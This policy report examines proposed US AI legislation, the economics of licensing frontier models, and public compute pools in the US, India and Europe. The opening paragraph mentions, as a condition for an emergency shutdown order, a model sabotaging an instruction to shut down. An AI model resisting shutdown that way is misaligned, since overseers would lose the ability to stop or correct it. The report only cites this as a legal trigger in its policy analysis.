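The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies less protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The company can go straight to a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force during the appeal and has no end date. But the Secretary can act only after something has gone wrong, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or causing at least 10 deaths. The bill also requires the company to warn users where practicable, and officials writing the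 rules must consider moving dependent services to a backup system or an older model. These provisions could matter more to a bank or a water utility than the company's right of appeal.

Senators were discussing something closer to a licence. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts.

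The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model for a time. It wants any such restriction, including one on an open-weight model, to be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law officials rely on. The FRONTIER Act provides for disclosure and eventual court review, but only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. It gives Congress information but no special power to overrule the Secretary.

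### Would licensing protect the companies already ahead?

The standard economic objection to licensing starts with fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer must spend $10 million a year on tests, lawyers and auditors to comply. That is a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $40 million a year, but only 0.02% of OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026.

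If the start-up has to hold a finished model for 90 days, it spends about another $10 million on wages and rent before the model earns anything, which doubles the burden. A large developer can sell its previous model in the meantime.

Thresholds are the usual reply, and they work fairly well against this particular objection. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so the start-up could not afford to train a model that the FRONTIER Act covers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The "large" tier starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years and the "very large" tier at $10 billion.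 The hypothetical $10 million a year is about 3% of annual AI spending at the first threshold and 0.3% at the second.

The thresholds have other weaknesses:

- **Fine-tuning.** The 10^26 count includes the original training run as well as later changes. A small firm that adapts someone else's very large open-weight model could not be sure from the text whether it had become a frontier developer.
- **Revenue.** Both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years but earned only $40 million would escape the risk plan, the audit and the verifier. That could describe a company that keeps its best model for itself.
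- **Direction.** Officials may raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. As better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, more capable models could fall below the line.

Exemptions can protect users whom a threshold might cover unintentionally. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who runs or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. If a government laboratory ran the required tests free of charge, taxpayers rather than the start-up would pay the fixed cost of $10 million. The Food and Drug Administration similarly waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. But a public laboratory needs enough staff, or delays will cost the start-up the money it saved on testing. There could also be too few private verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether there are enough.

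A second objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. American trucking is the classic case. From 1935, a new interstate carrier had to show that the public needed its service, and established carriers could object. Congress loosened the system only in 1980.

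This is worth watching for in AI. OpenAI urged congressional offices on September 9 to pass safety legislation, according to a report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks. One national rulebook is cheaper for a small developer to follow than several state ones, but it leaves the industry only one regulator to win over.

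The capture argument is not very strong for the bill as written, though, because the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies and the bill gives them no right to object to a rival's release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry resisted similar audits in an earlier bill, which suggests that incumbents did not expect to profit from them. The risk of capture would be greater under a true licence, because officials would decide who may enter the market and established companies would have more to gain from influencing them.

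### Duties to serve

Neither House bill would require a company to serve anyone. Older American laws imposed such duties on industries that other businesses could not do without. In the 1880s, railways gave secret discounts to favoured shippers, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required them to publish their rates and banned unreasonable preferences. The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request. In 1996, federal regulators ordered electricity companies that owned transmission lines to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own. Some rules went further and separated the network from the businesses that relied on it. From 1906, for example, railways could not carry most goods they had produced themselves.

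American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for applying this tradition to AI, where a few firms control chips, cloud computing and models. Licensing would be a convenient way to impose such duties, because the agency could make them a condition of the licence.

Under an equal-terms rule, Google could not give its own model developers better prices for computing power, or an earlier place in the queue, than it gives its customer Anthropic. A model company that sells a coding assistant could not block a rival's coding tool from using the same model. Separation would be harsher, because Google would have to split its cloud business from its AI laboratory and the model company would have to give up its coding assistant.

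These duties need not force providers to supply a dangerous tool to everyone who asks. Railways could refuse to carry explosives if they applied the same rule to every shipper. Under these duties, Anthropic could still have required strict security checks for access to Mythos, but it would have had to publish its conditions and, as far as capacity allowed, admit every organisation that met them. Foreign customers would benefit only if the statute covered them.

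Capping frontier developers' prices could discourage them from building the capacity that customers are short of. Electricity companies with a duty to serve usually had a territory to themselves and prices that covered their costs, but frontier developers have neither. Guaranteeing developers' returns would instead risk encouraging them to overinvest. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a firm whose permitted profit depends on its capital has a reason to buy too much of it, and the AI industry is already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

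Publishing prices can also raise them. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in the 1990s, prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded in 1997 that the published figures had probably helped suppliers avoid competing. Model companies already advertise their standard prices, so the risk comes from publishing the private discounts they give to large customers. A regulator could collect those in confidence and check them for favouritism.

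Separation can also eliminate savings. Google designs chips, data centres and models together, and a split might make all three more expensive. It is also unclear whether model makers are monopolists, given how close together the leaders are.

On this evidence, the case for equal terms is strongest for chips and cloud computing, where capacity is scarce and some suppliers compete with their own customers. The case for controlling model prices is weak while several companies sell close substitutes. Equal terms do not add capacity, so if there are only enough chips for half of the applicants, someone still has to decide how to ration them, and small buyers will do badly if the rule favours the largest orders.

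### Who should decide

The FRONTIER Act would give one politician, the Secretary of Commerce, the final say over emergency orders. The Secretary would have to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an order, but would appoint the Under Secretary and could ignore the advice. Expert panels would advise on which verifiers to license, and members of the public could comment on draft rules and report incidents in confidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, points out that it would not protect the jobs of employees who report incidents.

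A commission would spread the power more widely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Fixed terms protect members somewhat from political pressure, but how much depends on how far the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

A licensing law could also reserve seats for the public or civil-society groups. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees commonly include a voting consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. California's utility regulator lets consumer groups take part in its cases, and they can recover their costs if they contribute substantially to a decision.

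The argument for public seats is unusually strong here because the FRONTIER Act's test is only partly technical. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but whether its medical or economic benefits justify that risk is a question of values, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to help answer it. They would also lose out if officials were too cautious. Officials can expect blame for a disaster they allowed, but seldom for delaying a useful model by a year, and representatives of patients or small businesses could argue against such delays.

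One or two such members would often be outvoted. The right to see the evidence and appeal a decision may help them more than the seat. Who selects them also matters, because a president could fill a "public" seat with a supporter. They would be more useful in setting standards than in an emergency, when officials may have only hours to act on classified evidence.

The White House's commitment of September 29, 2026 instead leaves audits to company boards. Boards can see confidential material and act without waiting for a rule, but directors answer to the company and its owners. Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI must also consider a stated public purpose, but customers cannot enforce that duty. A board that controls an audit can choose a friendly auditor or set narrow questions.

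California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models and set up a register of AI auditors, IAPP reports. The FRONTIER Act would put the choice of verifiers under federal licensing and bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Under board-run audits, by contrast, neither a customer who loses access to a model nor a member of the public worried about its release can appeal to a public body.

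## National compute pools in the United States and India

A licensing law sets terms for companies that already have compute. Governments can also widen access by supplying compute to people who lack it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and India's IndiaAI Compute Portal do this through compute pools, which gather computing power from several owners and allot it to many users under common rules. Each pool serves a single country, unlike the AI computing centres that European governments fund jointly.

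NAIRR gives American researchers and teachers free use of public supercomputers and donated commercial services. The Indian government pays part of the bill when an approved start-up, researcher or public body rents chips from a private company.

### Where NAIRR's computing power comes from

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with more than a dozen other federal agencies. Much of the computing power comes from university supercomputers that NSF had already paid for. Companies and nonprofits donate cloud credits, chip time, software and access to their models.

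NSF lists each partner's pledge. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits on its Azure cloud. Nvidia offered $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service. The cloud company Voltage Park offered a million GPU-hours. The frontier laboratories pledged less. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and social effects, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic pledged API access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change.

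These donations can stop. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause". The donors may have already provided everything they promised, but DGX Cloud made up most of Nvidia's pledge, and an applicant who needed it that month had to find another resource.

The public machines are a steadier source. In January 2026 they included 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation chips at five university computing centres, in places such as San Diego, Pittsburgh and Austin. They also included several hundred older Nvidia A100s, some even older V100s, and specialised AI processors from companies such as Cerebras and Intel. NAIRR shares these machines with other scientific work, such as climate models and physics simulations.

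### How NAIRR chooses projects

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but they need not be US citizens to use most of the machines. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a federal computing centre near Chicago, lists the eligible organisations as universities, nonprofits, public agencies, and start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. The project must involve AI and its results must be openly available, so a company that wants to train a model and keep it secret would not qualify.

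Teams can submit a proposal of less than three pages at any time. In monthly rounds, at least two reviewers assess whether each project fits NAIRR's focus areas, the team is ready to start, and its estimate of GPU-hours is justified. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the successful projects to machines, and can change the amount they receive. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. Teams get a decision within three months, wait another one to three weeks for an account, and then have 12 months to use their allocation.

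Users pay nothing, so reviewers have to ration access. A 2024 copy of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, which left allocations to the reviewers' judgement of need. Relying on reviewers favours experienced teams. Dahan and colleagues warn applicants that proposals fail when a team cannot show that it has worked at a similar scale, which is hard for a small college that has never had the machines. A "start-up" allocation partly addresses this. It offers up to three months on one machine, after a review of no more than two weeks, so that a new team can collect evidence for a larger request.

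*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reported just over 400 after 18 months, so the pool added more users in the following year than in its first 18 months. These are counts of awards, so a university course with a few hundred GPU-hours counts as much as a laboratory with a hundred thousand.

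### The operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). In September, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The five-year, $35 million award pays for a single national web portal, user support, training, and coordination among the organisations that supply the machines.

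In its call for bids, NSF ruled out spending the $35 million on buying or running the hardware that researchers use. Even without that rule, the money would have bought only 700 H100-equivalents at the $50,000 each that Amazon's Indiana data centre cost, or about half of what NAIRR's university centres already had.

Money for new machines has to come from other budgets, possibly including the $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs that NSF announced in August 2026. Coordination is still worth paying for, since a biologist who has never used a supercomputer gains little from a list of 20 incompatible systems. But if demand keeps growing as it did in the past year and the supply of hardware does not, a better portal will mostly bring more people to the same machines.

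### How the IndiaAI portal works

In March 2024, India's government set aside ₹10,371.92 crore (a little over $1 billion) for its five-year IndiaAI Mission. It opened the mission's compute portal a year later. The portal offers GPU time from private data-centre companies rather than on government-owned chips. Companies bid an hourly price, and the government puts the successful bidders on an approved list. In the first tender, the lowest bid for each type of chip set the rate, and other bidders had to match it to join. Approved users choose a provider and receive a subsidy towards the bill.

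India's list of available GPUs grew from about 18,000 in the early rounds to more than 38,000. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing, puts the price at ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents, and describes this as nearly a third of the global average. A single price for all chips must be an average or a starting rate, because new Nvidia chips cost far more to rent than old ones.

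Accounts of the subsidy's size differ. *Democratising Compute in India*, from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, puts it at up to 40% of the cost. A cloud consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) put it at 40% to 60%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* relayed a report that companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, pay nothing. But the same article lists a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, on a ₹246.71 crore project by Sarvam, the start-up with the largest allocation. The 40% rate therefore has the best support. If users pay ₹65 after a 40% subsidy, the provider receives about ₹108 and the government pays the other ₹43.

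Start-ups must have official recognition and show experience with AI. Individual researchers need an h-index of at least 5, or five papers with at least five citations each. Small businesses and government bodies can also apply. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically in a monthly round, and a government committee reviews larger ones. Five thousand GPU-hours can run eight GPUs for 26 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a new task but not to train a large one from scratch.

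### Why so many enrolled chips had no subsidised users

According to the Takshashila Institution, just over 300 users were using 15,114 of the portal's GPUs in February 2026, about 40% of the official total. The government was nevertheless planning to add 25,000 more, mainly Nvidia's newer B200s.

The GPUs are distributed very unevenly around the average of 50 per user. Sarvam's allocation was 4,096 H100s, more than a quarter of all the chips in use in February if the allocation was still running then. Outlook Business expected three other model builders to get about as many each. Four allocations of that size would come to 16,384 GPUs, more than the February total, so some must have been smaller, finished or not yet begun. A handful of companies could still account for most of the use, and the other 300 or so users for very little.

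The Takshashila Institution tentatively blames bureaucracy, because a start-up that uses the subsidy saves money but has to wait for a committee. This explanation is plausible for large requests. Small requests go through automatically, so it is less convincing for them unless the eligibility rules stop people from applying.

Singh's interviews in June 2026 point to other causes. The consultant, Abhijeet Kate, said that leases last at most seven days, which is risky for a company in the middle of a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model). Kate also said that founders want predictable access more than cheap access, because they sell to their own customers at fixed prices. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs are better suited to inference (running finished models) than to large-scale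 training. Subbarao also mentioned past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer.

If the unused chips are the wrong kind, the government's plan to add B200s is reasonable, even though so much of the existing hardware went unused. If paperwork is the obstacle, the new chips will go unused too. Publishing approval times and the share of each type of chip in use would largely show which explanation is right.

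Underuse also costs the Indian government less than it would if the government owned the machines. The government pays a share of each approved user's bill, so it spends little or nothing on an enrolled chip that no approved user rents, and the provider may be renting that chip to a commercial customer. The people the scheme was meant to reach still lose out.

Later figures suggest that use grew. Outlook Business had earlier reported about ₹112 crore of subsidy paid out, and in May 2026 IndiaAI's portal showed ₹1,325.87 crore allocated. The allocated money was promised but not necessarily spent, so the true increase was probably smaller than twelvefold. At the end of June, Singh still put the pool at just over 38,000 GPUs.

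### How long each pool would take to perform 10^26 operations

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 training operations is a convenient yardstick for comparing these pools with the leading companies. The time a pool needs is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision (16 bits per number). Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run one.

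*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that the machines available to NAIRR in early 2024 had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. This is the usual figure for NAIRR's size, and it assumes half precision (16-bit numbers) and full utilisation. The Energy Department's Summit contributed 87.5% of the total, or about 3.3 exaFLOPS. Summit's advertised speed was only 0.2 exaFLOPS, because that figure is for the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulations, which its chips handle far more slowly.

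CSET puts the total at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. That figure fits a slower version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server. With the faster version used here, the equivalent is about 3,800. The total also includes Summit, which was due to close in October 2024 and does not appear in the January 2026 list, so the well-known figure is out of date.

| Chips counted | Peak speed (exaFLOPS) | Time for 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation |
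|---|---|---|
| NAIRR in early 2024 | 3.77 | 2.1 years |
| NAIRR in early 2024, without Summit | 0.47 | 17 years |
| NAIRR in January 2026, H100-generation chips only (1,360) | 1.35 | 5.9 years |
| IndiaAI, all 38,000 GPUs, if every one were an H100 | 37.6 | 77 days |
| IndiaAI, Sarvam's allocation (4,096 H100s) | 4.05 | 2 years |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 (equal to 1.7 million H100s) | 1,680 | 41 hours |

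Including NAIRR's older Nvidia chips would shorten its time from 5.9 years to about four and a half. India's 77 days is a best case, and would rise to five months if the average chip in its pool were half as fast as an H100, which is possible given what Subbarao said about the mix of chips.

Sarvam's allocation alone has three times as many H100-class chips as all of NAIRR's university centres. By CSET's figures, the original GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Sarvam could match that in roughly five months. An Indian start-up with a large allocation could therefore build a capable national model, but it could not keep up with the frontier. Training GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, would occupy the entire Indian pool for two years even if every chip were an H100.

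Each of these times also assumes that one project gets the whole pool. CSET calculated that NAIRR had allotted AI projects a total of 3.2 × 10^24 operations by mid-2024, about 3% of the yardstick. The whole NAIRR pool, running at full speed, could have done that much in 10 days.

### Why a pool is not one big machine

Even if every other user agreed to wait, NAIRR's chips could not efficiently train one large model together. In the standard method, each chip works through its own part of a batch of training data. All the chips must then combine their results and update the model before they begin the next step. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

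Splitting a job across different kinds of chips is difficult. A V100 is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so if both get equal shares of the work, the H100 is idle about seven-eighths of the time. Engineers can give the V100 a smaller share, but it also has less than half the memory, so a piece of the model that fits on the H100 may not fit on the V100. Cerebras and Intel processors also need different software.

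Distance causes more trouble, because connections between sites are slower than those within one. If a model has 100 billion weights at two bytes each, two sites have to exchange about 200 gigabytes to combine their results after a training step. This takes 16 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle for more than half of the time. Inside a single data centre, thousands of much faster links carry the same traffic in parallel.

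Researchers have found ways round this, such as training separately at each site and combining the results only once every few hundred steps, which greatly reduces the traffic but may make the model worse. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned all of them, filled them with similar chips and joined them with its own network. NAIRR's centres have separate owners and queues, and most of their users need the machines for other work. CSET concluded that no project would ever receive the whole pool, and the NAIRR Pilot advises applicants to choose one machine unless their work needs several sites. India's chips are likewise divided among competing companies, so for training a large model, the size of the biggest single cluster matters more than the 38,000 total.

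### What users get, and what they don't

Both pools provide shared resources for building and studying models. NAIRR is good for training a model to read medical scans, testing a new training method on a small scale, or teaching a class with real hardware. It also helps outsiders check large companies' work, since reviewers accept projects that test existing models for security and reliability. India's pool does more to support commercial products. Kate estimated that about 60% of demand came from start-ups that wanted to run chatbots and similar services, although training still used about 80% of the hours.

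The two pools differ in who benefits from the results. NAIRR's users must make theirs public, so a grant to one team can help thousands of others. The Indian portal has no such rule, which the Takshashila Institution criticises. It favours vouchers that work on any cloud meeting common technical standards, provided users release their models and data. The vouchers might reduce queueing, and the release condition would widen access to the results. But the condition might also deter start-ups whose only asset is a model that competitors don't have. One compromise would be to make the condition stricter as the subsidy rises, so that a company must publish its model if public money covers most of its compute, but not if it receives only a small discount.

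Indian experts also disagree about how widely to spread the chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the government should concentrate them on a few deserving players, because scale matters so much at the frontier. Subbarao favours guaranteed basic allocations for researchers in fields such as Indian-language AI and safety, with more for start-ups that show results, and warns that first come, first served rewards institutions that are good at writing proposals. Balaji is right about scale. Divided equally among 300 users, 38,000 GPUs come to about 127 each, and 127 H100s would need more than 60 years for 10^26 operations. But Subbarao's plan suits the pool better, because even undivided it is only about 2% of the size of OpenAI's fleet, and concentrating it would sacrifice most users' access for a poor chance of catching up.

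Neither pool entitles its users to a frontier model. NAIRR offers some API access to frontier models, but the donors choose how much and for what purposes, and the models' owners keep the weights. Users have no more say over how OpenAI or Anthropic runs its models than any other customer.

Users have a small say in running NAIRR. NSF requires the new operations centre to set up a user forum that elects its own chair and board. The forum can give feedback, but NSF oversees the centre, and the companies and institutions that supply the machines sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. In India, officials decide who is eligible, and a government committee decides on large requests.

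### Donors, foreign suppliers and annual budgets

NAIRR's partners donate resources voluntarily and can stop. During the pilot, UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million and that private industry was contributing $80 million a year in kind. Donated credits probably cost the donors less than their stated value, but replacing them at market prices would cost more than ten times the operations centre's annual budget of $7 million. The donors also benefit, because researchers who learn on one company's cloud may later pay to keep using it.

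India depends on foreign companies for chips, and the US government can restrict the supply. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. An export ban would leave India with the chips it already had but prevent replacements and upgrades. The Indian government is spending ₹76,000 crore to build a domestic semiconductor industry, which may eventually help, but its first plants are a long way from making an alternative to Nvidia's B200.

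Public funding is uncertain in both countries. Subbarao complained of volatile budgets in India and said that companies building foundation models need multi-year commitments. In the United States, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $3.96 billion in ordinary funding, which George Mason University describes as a cut of more than half. Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before, and the request still sets aside $655 million for AI, so NAIRR is safer than most of what NSF funds. It is still at risk, however, because NSF began cancelling existing grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on AI. The operations centre faces a performance review after two years, and its later funding depends on the money available.

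NAIRR also has no statute establishing it. It began under an executive order that Trump revoked, although an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. The CREATE AI Act would establish it by law. Senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026), and in June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0. A statute would make it harder for a president or an NSF director to close NAIRR, but Congress would still have to approve its funding every year.

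## Europe's jointly funded AI computing centres

European governments buy and share computers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its members are the EU, a few industry associations, and more than 30 countries, including some outside the EU such as Norway. Its AI Factories are publicly run supercomputing centres for researchers and start-ups. Its planned AI Gigafactories would each hold several times as many chips, but private companies would build and run them and sell most of the computing time.

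### How countries share a EuroHPC machine

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) allows the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC and requires the participating countries to at least match what it spends. For a large supercomputer, the EU and a group of countries split the cost and divide the computing time in proportion to what each paid. Half the computing time on LUMI, a machine in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to EuroHPC, which awards it through Europe-wide competitions, so researchers in countries that paid nothing towards LUMI can still compete for it. A consortium of countries led by Finland divides the other half, and each country chooses its own users.

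The AI Factories build on these supercomputers. In June 2026, EuroHPC JU counted 19 factories in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. The factories give small companies free, tailored support. The supercomputers are mainly for publicly funded research, public services, and innovation by start-ups and small firms.

The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for companies bidding to build gigafactories. JUPITER would need about four months to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists machines and centres but gives no number of AI Factory users to compare with NAIRR's 900 teams or the roughly 300 on India's portal.

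### What a gigafactory would be

A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI Factory. In November 2025, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) put the cost at €3–5 billion each. By July 2026, EuroHPC's estimate was at least €4–5 billion. It wants up to seven, in two sizes:

| | Medium site | Large site |
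|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per site (not yet approved) | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's funding at each site. If all seven sites open at the minimum size, they will together have computing power equal to 220,000 H100 chips, or 13% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. After expansion they would have the equivalent of 600,000, or about a third of OpenAI's end-2025 total. One large site at full size could perform 10^26 operations in a month, but it would need nine months to train a model like GPT-6 Astra.

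### What the January 2026 regulation allows

EuroHPC needed a new legal basis for sites that private companies would run. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on EU law, adopted one on January 16, 2026.

**Ownership.** The regulation lets the EU support a gigafactory either by paying up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. If the EU pays for equipment, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part for at least five years. EuroHPC chose to buy time in the current call for bids, so the public will own none of the machines under that call.

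**Suppliers.** The regulation restricts or excludes companies from non-participating countries where their involvement would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. It does not use the term "high-risk suppliers", which the EU usually applies to companies such as Huawei. Suppliers that a consortium selects must meet the same conditions. EuroHPC's resulting list of eligible countries includes OECD members (mostly rich democracies) and countries that have certain technology agreements with the EU. American companies qualify because the United States is an OECD member. China is not, so a Chinese chipmaker could take part only if one of those agreements covered China.

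The EU's computing time is free for public bodies, for companies doing EU-funded research, and for innovation by small and growing firms. EuroHPC may also hold a competition for free time to develop open frontier models, which the winners must make widely available to public authorities, researchers and businesses. Countries decide who uses the time they buy.

EuroHPC's Governing Board selects the winning consortia. In this selection, the European Commission, the EU's executive, casts half of the votes, and Norway and other non-EU members have no vote. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of 55% of the participating EU member states, representing 65% of their population.

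Each site also has a public body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval to change the site's ownership or purpose, or to serve a foreign customer that might threaten EU interests. When the Governing Board votes on matters concerning this body, each country's share of the vote depends on how much it paid, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. Suppose one country contributes €120 million to a large site and another contributes €80 million. If the Commission keeps its usual half of the votes, the countries have 30% and 20%, so of the two, only the larger contributor can block a decision alone.

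### How many GPU-hours the public would get

The 17% limit is not the public's share of computing time, though the two are easy to confuse. The calculation below covers one large site during its first five years. It assumes that national funds exactly match the EU's €200 million and that the site has the minimum 40,000 H100-equivalents.

The average price of €2.90 per chip-hour is also an assumption. EuroHPC plans to use 60% of its initial hours for platforms for developing models and 40% for ready-to-use AI services. The average is based on an example in its tender rules, where the platforms cost €2.50 per chip-hour and the services cost €3.50.

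| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Public money over five years | €400 million |
| Price per H100-hour (assumed) | €2.90 |
| Hours the money buys | 138 million |
| Hours the site can supply in five years | 1,752 million |
| Public share | 8% |

Newer chips do more work per hour, so real bids may be much cheaper per H100-equivalent. At half the price, the public share would be 16%.

The EU's half of the purchase comes to 69 million GPU-hours over five years. A single training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million, so it would use up the EU's entire share at that site, even if all of it were available for training. The combined public hours could instead give 5,500 small projects a year 5,000 GPU-hours each, the most that India's portal approves automatically.

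At the same assumed prices, the €2 billion of public money for the opening phase at all seven sites would buy continuous use of about 15,500 H100-equivalents, fewer than JUPITER alone has.

Owning part of the equipment would have given the public more computing time for the same money. An owner's share of computing time equals its share of the equipment cost, and the consortium pays the running costs. If the equipment at the large site cost €2 billion (another assumed figure), €400 million would secure 20% of the hours instead of 8%. Under the 8% arrangement, however, governments pay nothing until the site works and do not have to dispose of ageing chips.

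### Ten governments' concerns and the delays that followed

Every delegation voted for the regulation, but the Council of the EU recorded a statement by France, Germany, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria, Denmark, Czechia and Lithuania. The ten countries supported gigafactories but were worried about the clarity and legal soundness of the Commission's plans for carrying out the regulation. The Commission expected binding funding commitments within weeks, but had not shown governments the draft procurement agreement, call for bids or hosting agreement. The ten countries wanted time to check that the sites would meet their technical and security needs and use their preferred financing terms.

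The regulation was urgent because countries could use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund only if they transferred it to EuroHPC by August 31, 2026. The Council of the EU (2025) had warned that the normal timetable for bringing the regulation into force would leave them less time to do so.

EuroHPC invited bids on July 30, 2026, a month before the recovery-fund deadline. It had first planned to do so in the last quarter of 2025. By the time it did, 18 member states had signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and bidders could read a model contract, so the ten governments had got some of what they wanted.

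Bids for every site were originally due on November 12, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of December 3 for large sites and February 4, 2027 for medium ones. EuroHPC extended the medium-site deadline so that governments could finish their budget procedures and formally commit money, which a member state must do to host a gigafactory.

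Only about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion in funding was committed, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. This is the EU's contribution to the opening phase. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating, and EuroHPC hopes to raise more than €20 billion from private investors. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, just enough to match the EU's opening payment for one medium site. By comparison, Mobile Europe reported that Microsoft and Google together committed more than €14 billion to data centres in Portugal and Germany on a single day in November 2025.

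Companies that expressed interest in an informal 2025 call expected to buy at least three million of the latest GPUs in total, according to a Commission statement relayed by BeBeez. Their responses were not binding. Lockwood, who follows supercomputing, lists prospective bidders including a Nokia-led group from Finland, Estonia and Latvia that wants to build beside LUMI, and a Romanian group with no clear industrial leader.

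EuroHPC planned to choose winners in early 2027, and the winners have up to 18 months to open their sites. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The medium sites could open later, since their bids are not due until February.

### Public users and paying customers

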